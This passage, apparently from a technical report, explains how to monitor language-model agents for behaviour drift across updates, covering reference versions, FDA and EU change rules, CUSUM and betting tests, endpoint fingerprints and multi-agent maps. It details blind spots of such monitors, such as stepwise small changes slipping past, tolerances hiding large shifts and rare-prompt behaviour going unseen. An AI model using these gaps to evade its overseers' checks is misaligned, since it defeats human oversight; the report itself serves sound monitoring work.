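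The tester could instead divide a total tolerance among the updates, but this requires far more answers than comparing the current version directly with the first one. A total of 5 points over 16 updates leaves about 0.3 points for each. Because the required number of answers grows with the square of the precision, each test would need 256 times as many answers as one test with a 5-point tolerance.

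Comparing only with the last version is safe if every update must be a proven improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this for agents whose surrounding software changes repeatedly. Let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest gain that the evidence supports for accepted update $k$. If the chances of a wrong acceptance add up to no more than $\beta$, then with probability at least $1 - \beta$,

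$$\text{final score} - \text{initial score} \ge \sum_k \Delta_k$$

Keeping the total risk to 5% over 16 updates limits each test to a risk of about 0.3%. The result gives little protection if the tester accepts small losses, since a guarantee that each update loses no more than 2 points still allows a total loss of up to 32 points over 16 updates. This form of the theorem also assumes that the tasks stay the same.

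Recent designs for self-updating systems differ on which version to keep as the reference. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that selects an improved configuration, simplifies it, and checks that the simplified version is not much worse than the selected one. This separates the effect of simplification from that of the earlier changes, but it allows a new loss in every round. With a tolerance of half a point, 20 simplifications could together lower the score by 10 points and still pass every check, although other improvements might offset the loss. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing models, keeps the original version unchanged and available for every later comparison, so that a series of local gains cannot hide an overall decline.

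The retailer can compare each new version with several earlier ones. Comparing it with the previous version shows the effect of the latest update, or the joint effect if the release combines several changes. Comparing it with the first version shows the accumulated drift, and comparing it with the best version so far shows whether the agent has lost earlier improvements. All three comparisons can use the same answers from the new version, so they add little work if the older versions' answers are stored. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) advises keeping separate evidence for development, acceptance and independent reporting. The retailer could follow this by reserving some orders for an occasional comparison with the first version and never using them to improve the agent.

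A comparison with the first version will also pick up changes the retailer wanted. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare before training which kinds of input an update may affect. The tester can check that decisions on all other inputs have stayed the same, even over a series of updates and without knowing the correct answers. If the retailer declares that its next three updates concern only express orders, its agent should still treat ordinary orders as the first version did. The check needs to cover different kinds of ordinary order, because the paper's experiments show that an update can seem to leave other inputs unaffected on average while completely changing the decisions in one category.

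Sometimes the first version stops being a sensible reference. If the timber firms agree that "deadline" will always mean the arrival date, their agents should behave differently from before. The firms should then choose a new reference version, record the reason and keep the old answers. They should not change the reference merely because a version has passed its test, since each version would then be compared only with the one before it.

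### How current rules choose the reference

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes. The plan must describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the approved methods and the updated device meets the approved performance criteria.

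In a webinar on the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), agency staff said that the modified device should remain as safe and effective as the version without any of the changes. The maker also has to assess the impact of the changes individually and together. Both points guard against bio-creep, because small losses are assessed together and against the unmodified device. The webinar covered the December 2024 version of the guidance, and the FDA now lists one dated August 2025.

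The U.S. Code also limits which version can serve as a standard for other devices. A maker can often get a new device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. Only the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan can be a predicate, so a maker can't use a version that got worse over several planned updates. Small losses could still add up if the FDA authorised a series of new devices, each by comparison with the previous one, but the agency would review each one.

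The European Union's voluntary code of practice helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. That chapter could cover the companies whose models the timber firms rent, but not the timber firms' own agents.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, the provider does not have to arrange independent external evaluations. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

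The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on simple tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The reference can be an earlier version or a model released at the same time. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and relies on its safety case for Opus when it assesses Sonnet.

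Under this rule, providers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The chapter does not expressly say whether a model that qualified by comparison can later become a reference itself. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up, as in the bio-creep simulation. Comparing every new model with one that went through the full assessment, including external evaluation, would prevent this. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the chapter gives the provider six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it had skipped.

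Companies that sign the code must also set and explain their own triggers for retesting a model with quick evaluations, such as a certain amount of time or training, or the addition of new tools. They must update their full risk report when they have reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. The chapter's examples include material changes from further training, extra tools or more computing power per answer, as well as serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If a company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed, will soon have a more capable successor or count as similarly safe.

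If a company checks for material changes by comparing each update only with the previous release, it could make 16 small changes without triggering a new assessment. The six-month deadline limits how long this can continue for the most capable models. For other models, the company can avoid the problem by comparing each update with the version described in its last full report, since that is the version whose risks it judged acceptable.

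## Testing continuously without false alarms piling up

A tester who checks every update runs the same test many times, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the retailer's tester runs one independent test a week at a 5% false alarm rate, and the agent never changes. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it. The tester could run each weekly test at the 0.1% significance level, which brings the risk of a false alarm over the year back to about 5%. But stricter tests miss more real changes, and testing each week separately ignores a small excess that persists for months.

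False alarms pile up faster when a test is repeated after every new answer. In Li's study of changing graders, a test at the 5% level was rerun on the most recent scores after each new one. Among streams of only 240 scores in which the grader had not changed, it raised an alarm in 75% on one dataset and 67% on another. When the grader did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

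### Alarm time and detection delay

A continuous monitor needs different performance measures from a single test. The alarm time is when the monitor reports a change, and the detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. The average time between false alarms is the average time the monitor runs on an unchanged system before raising an alarm. For the weekly 5% test, this average is 20 weeks. It would have to be about 1,000 weeks to keep the risk of a false alarm in any one year near 5%.

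A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing a monitor. Because of the delay, the alarm time is also a poor estimate of when the change happened. An alarm on 20 March may be caused by an update made in February.

### The CUSUM procedure

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence. Let $x_t$ be the disagreement rate in week $t$ between the retailer's current agent and the stored answers of its reference version. Then

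$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k\big)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal disagreement rate and $k$ is an allowance for chance. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise.

Suppose the agent answers 400 orders a week, the normal rate is 3%, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 5%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the change of interest, which is 1 point here. Each week then adds the excess over 4%. With a threshold of 2 points, a run might look like this:

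| Week | Disagreement rate | Excess over 4% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.50% | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.50% | −1.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.00% | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.50% | +0.50 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 5.25% | +1.25 | 2.75 (alarm) |

The sum was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the change came soon afterwards.

If disagreements are independent, this monitor raises a false alarm about once in 400 weeks and detects a rise to 5% after about three weeks on average. A rule that tested each week separately would need a threshold of 5.75% to keep false alarms about as rare, and no week in the table reaches that. CUSUM's advantage is greatest for small changes. It detects a rise to 4% after about 10 weeks, compared with about 18 for the one-week rule.

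*Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with the first theory, published in 1971, of how short the worst-case detection delay can be. He showed that CUSUM is close to the best possible. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that CUSUM is exactly optimal when the tester knows how the data behave both before and after the change.

The tester has to estimate the normal rate, and a small error in that estimate can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true rate for an unchanged agent is 4% and the tester believes it is 3%, false alarms come every 10 weeks instead of every 400. An estimate from one baseline run of 400 orders has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so an error of this size is quite likely. Ten independent baseline runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points.

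### Testing by betting

A betting test limits false alarms without needing simulations to set its threshold. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, here that the agent disagrees with its reference version on no more than 3% of orders. After each new order, the tester multiplies the wealth by 5/3 if the two disagree and by 95/97 if they agree. At a true rate of 3%, the average multiplier is

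$$0.03 \times \tfrac{5}{3} + 0.97 \times \tfrac{95}{97} = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1$$

At a lower rate, the expected multiplier is below 1, so the wealth can't grow on average while the null hypothesis holds. If the rate has risen to 5%, the wealth tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 520 orders.

The tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees that

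$$\Pr\big[\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha\big] \le \alpha$$

if nothing has changed. To see why, imagine many testers who each stop betting as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Since no bet was favourable, their average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of them had reached 20, those testers alone would bring the average above 1. The argument doesn't depend on how often anyone looks at the wealth, so the tester may check it after every order, stop early or carry on for as long as they like. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. They call a non-negative quantity an e-value if its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and the multipliers above are e-values.

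Li's betting monitor raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams, below its 10% limit. Li also tried the Page-Hinkley method, a close relative of CUSUM, setting its threshold on 60 unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of unchanged streams on the two datasets, but it detected a slightly more lenient grader in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting monitor. A differently tuned Page-Hinkley detector might have done better.

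### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, brought this method to changes in a model's behaviour. To their knowledge, nobody had used sequential testing for this purpose before. Their test compares an old and a new version as follows:

1. The tester gives the next prompt from a stream to both versions.
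2. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the old version's score $b$ and the new version's $b'$.
3. A small neural network $\varphi$ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training on earlier scores teaches it to give higher numbers to scores typical of the old version.
4. The tester multiplies the wealth by
$$\frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$
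where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.
5. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the test continues with the next prompt.

The network learns what to bet on, so the tester doesn't have to specify in advance how the scores might change. Because each bet is fixed before the scores are revealed, $\varphi(b) - \varphi(b')$ averages zero if the two versions behave alike, whatever the network has learned.

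With a tolerance above zero, the null hypothesis is that no network of the allowed kind could make that average difference larger than $\varepsilon$. The average multiplier is then at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. For a yes-or-no score, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a change of about 5 percentage points if the network may use almost its whole range. For graded scores, $\varepsilon$ has no such simple meaning. A tolerance also slows detection, because the bets have to make up for the division in step 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, that division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

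Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When the test compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three originals. One of the ten Llama checkpoints had a false alarm rate of 8%, but that is 2 of 24 runs and could easily be chance.

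They also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores, after every 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for each of two models and none for the third, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for the betting test. The difference is too small to show much. Both versions answered the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes and may have reduced its false alarms. Li's results are much clearer evidence of the harm from repeated testing.

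In the experiments with a tolerance, the results depended heavily on its value. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks largely unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. When the tolerance was set to 0.0038, the effect of changing the model's sampling settings, the test detected all five in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. At much higher tolerances, it correctly stopped reporting them.

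The tolerance for translation was the effect of adding examples to the prompt. For two models with 8 billion parameters, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test nearly always found a difference within 100 prompts. For two larger models, it gave 0.0604, and the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although one model's average translation score was 55% higher than the other's (0.123 against 0.079). Adding examples had improved the weaker model's score by almost as much. A rule for choosing the tolerance can therefore seem reasonable and still allow a large change.

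Estimating the distance is also difficult. For two of the checkpoints with their safety training removed, the estimate was still rising after the network had trained on the whole dataset, so a tolerance based on the estimate depends on how much data the tester used. The test also needs a good scoring function. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed to find hidden behaviour that appears only on rare prompts.

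If the old version is no longer available, the tester can use its stored answers instead, but can use each one only once. At 100 prompts a week, 10,000 stored answers would last almost two years.

### Monitoring with fixed prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that reuses one set of prompts indefinitely. Every few hours, it takes a "fingerprint" by sending 800 short requests and turning the answers into embeddings. It compares each new fingerprint with the baseline by measuring how much further apart answers are between the two fingerprints than within each one, and uses a permutation test to calculate a p-value. It then converts the p-values into e-values and accumulates the evidence until it crosses a threshold.

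One standard conversion is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

which averages 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, so two in a row would multiply the wealth by 25 and raise an alarm at a threshold of 20. One such p-value would not.

In trials with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Accumulating evidence helps most with small, lasting changes like this one. In live use, the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

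The shared baseline weakens the statistical guarantee. Multiplying e-values is safe only if, when the model hasn't changed, each one averages at most 1 given all earlier results. But if the baseline fingerprint is unusual by chance, later comparisons with it will all tend to give low p-values, and the monitor will count the same chance result repeatedly as new evidence. The paper doesn't explain how it allows for this or report a false alarm rate. The trials produced no alarms before the changes, but each had only a few fingerprints by then. A tester who uses this design should check for false alarms by running it for several weeks on a model they host themselves and know is unchanged.

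### Late, slow and small changes

A simple betting test becomes slower the longer nothing happens, because losing bets use up the wealth. In the example with disagreements, 2,000 orders at the normal rate of 3% typically reduce the wealth to about 0.00006. If the rate then rises to 5%, the wealth needs about 2,200 more orders to reach 20, instead of 520. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, call this a well-known disadvantage and recommend combining betting with CUSUM. With $L_t$ as the latest multiplier, the monitored value becomes

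$$M_t = L_t \times \max(M_{t-1},\, 1)$$

so each new bet starts with a wealth of at least 1. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses $M_{t-1} + 1$ in place of the maximum. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the tester can't calculate an exact threshold, because with the same threshold it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM version.

The tester gives up the lifetime guarantee to get this speed. With a threshold of $c$, both procedures guarantee only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ observations. A threshold of 20 would allow a false alarm every 20 orders on average. At 400 orders a week, the tester needs a threshold of about 20,800 to keep false alarms an average of a year apart. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports a common view that a lifetime guarantee is stricter than necessary and that false alarms only need to be rare. A tester who does want a lifetime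 guarantee can divide the initial wealth among bets that start at different times, but the detection delay then grows slowly with the time before the change.

A bet designed for large changes can also miss smaller ones. The example bet targets a rise to 5% and loses money whenever the true rate is below about 3.9%, so it would probably never detect a rise to 3.8%. The tester can instead split the wealth equally among three bets that target 3.5%, 5% and 10%. The average of valid bets is also valid, so the guarantee still holds. The tester would have at least a third of the wealth that the 5% bet alone would have produced, so detecting a rise to 5% would take at most about 190 more orders.

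Gradual drift is a problem mainly when the baseline moves too, as in the day-by-day comparisons of log-probability tracking. A longer window helps, but Shin and colleagues note that the best length depends on the size of the change, which the tester doesn't know. Vovk and colleagues show a similar effect in a test that compares each observation with all earlier ones. They trained models on white wines and then switched to red. In some runs the evidence of a change grew at first and then levelled off, because the earlier observations had come to include many red wines. The false alarm guarantee still held, but the test lost its power to detect the change.

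An adaptive threshold can cause the same loss. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM detector that adjusts its threshold to produce alarms at a chosen long-run rate. As printed, the formula raises the threshold when there is no alarm, which seems to be a sign error. Even with the sign corrected, a detector with a fixed target alarm rate will gradually adapt to a lasting change. A fixed baseline and threshold avoid this.

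### Dependent observations and changing inputs

Observations from a deployed agent are rarely independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users react to earlier answers and that tools and stored data feed back into later prompts. Because of this dependence, a CUSUM threshold calculated for independent data may give far too many false alarms. The tester should set the threshold using long runs of the unchanged system that include the usual dependence.

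Betting tests don't require independence, but the average multiplier must be at most 1 given everything that has already happened. Suppose serving noise raises the disagreement rate to 6% when the server is busy, while quieter periods keep the overall average at 3%. During a busy spell of 300 orders, the bet in the example would typically multiply the wealth by almost 28, enough for a false alarm. The tester could restore the guarantee by betting against the highest normal rate instead of the average, but small changes would then be harder to detect. If both the old and new versions are available, running them side by side is better because the same conditions affect both.

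Side-by-side testing also helps when the inputs change. In the test by Richter and colleagues, both versions answer the same prompts, so a new mix of prompts can cause a false alarm only if the tolerance is above zero. For example, two versions that differ by 2 points on ordinary orders and 10 on urgent ones differ by 2.8 points overall when a tenth of orders are urgent, but by 6 when half are. A test with a 5-point tolerance would then report a change, though neither version had been updated in the meantime.

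The same approach can monitor the gap between the retailer's and the supplier's agents. Shin and colleagues describe a betting test for two streams of data that start out alike. Its guarantee holds even if both streams drift, as long as they drift together, so like any pairwise comparison, it misses drift that both agents share.

### Restarting after an alarm

After an alarm, the tester has to decide what to compare later answers with. The fingerprint monitor automatically makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline. This lets it detect a second change, but the first change becomes part of the baseline without anyone approving it. Resetting the baseline this way can also cause repeated alarms. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model at the hosting company DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. Repeated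 alarms could occur when an endpoint sends requests to several kinds of server, because each new baseline may reflect only one of them. Collecting the baseline over several days would reduce this problem.

A lifetime guarantee of 5% covers only the period up to the first alarm. If the tester restarts with the same threshold, each restart carries another 5% risk of a false alarm. To keep the total below 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for the first period, 1.25% for the second and so on, but detecting drift then takes longer. According to Vovk and colleagues, the guarantee on frequency still holds when the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure restarts after every alarm, with false alarms making up no more than $1/c$ of observations in the long run.

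These guarantees assume the new baseline is sound. Xie notes that after a real change, the tester may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the new behaviour. The retailer would then need several new baseline runs before the CUSUM monitor could restart. Until then, the tester can keep comparing the agent with the last version the retailer approved.

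## Monitoring a whole group of systems over time

The number of possible tests grows much faster than the number of agents. Twelve agents form

$$\frac{12 \times 11}{2} = 66 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12 \times 11 \times 10}{6} = 220 \text{ triples}$$

If twelve firms each update their agent once a month, and the tester tries each new version with the other 11 agents, the tester must run 132 pair trials a month. This counts each pair twice, once for each partner's update. At 100 conversations per trial, the agents would hold 13,200 conversations a month. Standard benchmarks are also expensive: Johnson and Helm (2026) report in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* that a full benchmark can regularly cost more than $2,000 per agent, so testing all twelve each month could cost over $24,000.

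Pair comparisons take far less work, because each agent answers the probes once per round and the tester computes all 66 distances from the stored answers. A thirteenth agent would add 12 pairs but only one more set of answers. The tester can also compare answers across months, so a year of monthly rounds gives 144 sets of answers and 10,296 distances between them.

### A map of all the agents

Nobody can read 10,296 distances one by one. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn such a collection into a map called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space, on which each point is one agent at one time. The method has four steps:

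1. At each time, every agent answers every probe several times. The tester turns the answers into embeddings and averages them for each probe.
2. For any two points, the tester combines the differences over all probes into one distance,
$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{q} \lVert \bar x_q - \bar y_q \rVert^2}$$
where $\bar x_q$ and $\bar y_q$ are the two average embedded answers to probe $q$.
3. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling looks for positions in a few dimensions whose distances match the calculated ones as closely as possible.
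4. Permutation tests check whether one agent, or a group of agents, has moved further than chance would explain.

Such a map shows drift as the movement of one agent's point over time, and divergence as a growing distance between two agents' points.

The number of repeats should stay the same from month to month, because averages of fewer answers are noisier and noise makes points look further apart. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single answers to a probe, and the two averages use $R$ and $R'$ answers, the squared distance for that probe is too large by $\sigma^2/R + \sigma^2/R'$ on average. A month with 5 repeats instead of 25 would therefore appear further from every other month.

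Some evidence suggests that positions on such a map reflect behaviour beyond the probes. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, used an earlier version of the method that covers a single point in time. They made 550 variants of one Llama 2 model by adding a sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher to every prompt. For each variant, the sentence mentioned either his statistics or his support for eugenics. A map based on 100 questions separated the two kinds of variant. A variant's position also helped predict how often it would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?", which was not one of the 100 questions.

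### Testing one agent and testing a group

To test one agent, Bridgeford and Helm measure how far it moves on the map between two times. They then run a permutation test, shuffling the agent's answers to each probe between the two times and placing the shuffled versions on the same map.

The group test uses

$$\delta = 2\,\bar D_{\text{old, new}} - \bar D_{\text{old, old}} - \bar D_{\text{new, new}}$$

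where each term is an average map distance between different agents, at the times shown. To find out how large $\delta$ could be by chance, the test randomly swaps the old and new positions of some agents. This takes far less computing than testing each agent, because the distances themselves never change.

The formula implies that the group test can't replace the individual tests. If one agent moves and the others don't, the terms cancel and $\delta$ is exactly zero, however far that agent moves. The statistic grows when several agents move in the same direction, so it complements pair comparisons, which miss shared movement.

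Very small groups are also a problem. With four agents, there are only 16 patterns of swaps, and two of these (swapping nobody and swapping everybody) always reproduce the observed value. The p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125, so a test of four retailers could not find a significant change at the 5% level. With twelve agents, the lower limit is about 0.0005.

### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

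Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 agents, each imitating a member of the US Congress. All ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. For every question, an agent received the two most relevant tweets that its member had posted up to that date. The model never changed, so any real drift had to come from the growing collection of tweets.

The agents answered questions for 14 dates, two a year from 2018 to 2024. There were 100 questions each on public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate. Each agent answered every question 25 times, giving about 3.5 million answers per topic. Generating all of them took roughly 126 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI.

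If the method works, the COVID-19 pandemic should have moved the agents' answers on public health more than their answers on sweets. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved on average, and checked whether the largest movements came close to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

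| Topic | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The contrast with sweets supports the method, but the contrast with politics is much weaker evidence because its two results differ by 0.17, and with only 13 intervals, chance alone typically produces values of about 0.2 in either direction. The study also covers only one event and one underlying model.

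The agents drifted on all three topics, including sweets. A tester who had asked only about public health might have attributed all the drift to the pandemic. For the timber firms, questions unrelated to orders could serve the same purpose as those about sweets. If answers to the unrelated questions also drift, the change is probably a general one, such as a new writing style.

### False alarms on the map

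In simulations, the test for one agent raised false alarms for 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, although its nominal rate was 5%. With 99 unchanged agents, that would mean between 5 and 10 false alarms at every comparison. The excess arises because the answers being shuffled also helped to determine the map's axes. To correct this, Bridgeford and Helm propose using half of each agent's repeats to set the axes and the other half for the test. The table shows the effect in simulations with 25 agents and 10 probes.

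| Repeats per probe | False alarms, original test | False alarms, split test | Power, original test | Power, split test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10% | 4–5% | 83% | 68% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% | 91% | 78% |
| 50 | 7% | 5–6% | 97% | 94% |

The researchers kept the original test for the Congress agents because reducing its false alarm rate to 5% would have quadrupled the computation needed. The split test is better for a tester who has to act on each alarm. The group test's false alarm rate was close to 5% throughout.

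### How the probes and the embedding shape the map

A map can show only differences that the probes reveal. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) trained 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them partly on questions about politics and government. Five probes on politics separated the two halves clearly, while five on unrelated subjects did so only weakly.

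There is also a proven limit on how often a random set of probes fails completely. In the simplest case, where the systems differ in one respect and a share $\rho$ of possible probes cannot detect the difference, the chance that all $m$ probes miss it is $\rho^m$. If one probe in ten can detect it, a set of 50 will miss it about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$). If only one in a hundred can, a set of 100 will miss it 37% of the time.

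The test can miss a change even when a relevant probe is included, because the distance also adds up noise from all the other probes. Bridgeford and Helm simulated this with 20 probes, where the change affected only some of them. The table gives the power of the split test.

| Share of probes affected | Same change on each affected probe | Same total change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 80% |
| 10% | 8% | 78% |
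| 25% | 12% | 70% |
| 50% | 39% | 80% |
| 100% | 79% | 78% |

In the first row, the test detects a change on one probe in 20 hardly more often than it raises a false alarm, unless the change is very large. It would probably miss the new meaning of "deadline", which alters only a few words in the answers to a few orders. The tester therefore still has to compare dates, prices and quantities exactly.

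The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. When Bridgeford and Helm repeated the public-health analysis with four embedding models, the rankings of intervals by amount of change were almost identical (correlations above 0.99). This is reassuring for broad shifts, but it doesn't show that any of the four models would detect a change from "arrive" to "leave".

Records of an agent's work, such as its plans and tool calls, need more preparation than short answers. Johnson and Helm found that embeddings of raw records mostly reflect which system, model family and surrounding software produced them. A map of twelve firms' raw records might show little more than who built which agent, and new surrounding software could look like a large change in behaviour. Johnson and Helm had a language model summarise each record under fixed headings written for the task, such as how the agent found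 the relevant code, and then embedded the summaries. This removed much of the unwanted information but kept the information about whether the agent had succeeded. The timber firms could use headings such as "date agreed" and "approval sought", and pin the version of the summarising model.

Johnson and Helm also used these summaries to estimate an agent's full benchmark score from a few tasks. On a software-repair benchmark, the best estimate from 20 randomly chosen tasks was off by about 4 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking but not for detecting small drift. The estimate also relied on records from about a hundred systems that had already taken the benchmark, which the timber firms would not have.

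The map also misses some changes because it uses only average answers. If half of an agent's replies become more formal and half less formal, the average may stay the same although hardly any reply is like the old ones. Counting how often the agent's answers to the same question disagree would catch this.

Helm and a small group of collaborators have done most of the research on these maps, so an independent trial on deployed agents would be valuable.

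### Fixed and moving references for a group

A group can also have its own alarm limits. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) summarise the whole map at each time as a single number and raise an alarm when it is too many standard deviations from its average over a reference period. In their simulation, five agents asked one another questions, and the correct answers to some of those questions kept changing.

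With a fixed reference period, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, even though this learning was intended. With a moving reference covering the latest 200 steps, the alarms mostly stopped. But as with a single agent, unwanted changes also become part of a moving reference. Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift fills the whole window, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate.

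It therefore makes sense to keep both references for a group whose agents have memory. If only the fixed reference raises an alarm, a person needs to decide whether the change was wanted. Neither chart shows which agent is responsible.

The map must also stay fixed. The basic method calculates the positions for all times together, so adding December's data could shift the points for January. Helm and colleagues suggest placing new points on a map built from the reference period. But a fixed map cannot show movement in a direction it doesn't contain, so the tester should also track the original distances.

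### Interacting copies are not independent samples

Running the whole group together raises a different statistical problem, because the agents' errors may not be independent. If twelve agents process a month of orders and all misread the deadlines, they may have made twelve separate mistakes, or one agent may have made a mistake that the others copied.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied how interaction changes identical agents. Each run used eight copies of one Qwen3 model, with the same instructions and settings. The copies had to divide a budget. Half received a private briefing that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half received a different one. In some runs the copies then talked for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk at all. In a third set of runs, each copy wrote alone for 30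 rounds, with the same number of model requests as in the conversation runs.

Before and after, every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The table shows the average change in answers, on a scale from 0 to 20, for two budgets.

| Arrangement | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing, then writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
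| Briefing, then conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation increased the change by about 0.9 in both cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). But writing alone produced about three-quarters of that increase, and the remaining difference between conversation and writing alone could be due to chance. A long working history therefore seems to matter more than contact with other agents. In further tests, the effect was close to zero for GPT-4.1 mini but between 1.3 and 1.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

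A change in the agents' average answers doesn't by itself make them dependent on one another. Dependence means that agents from the same run resemble each other more than agents from different runs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between agents in the same run and each run has $k$ agents, the usual correction is

$$\text{effective number of agents} = \frac{\text{total number of agents}}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

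For the runs with conversation, Zheng and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at −0.08 and 0.03. They treated the negative value as zero, so 64 agents counted as 64 independent ones in the first case and about 52 in the second. The largest correction they report, a factor of 1.9, comes from runs in which the agents never interacted, so conversation cannot have caused it. All these estimates are imprecise because each rests on only five or eight runs. The study provides good evidence that 30 rounds of work change an agent, but weak evidence that conversation made these copies more alike on the questionnaire.

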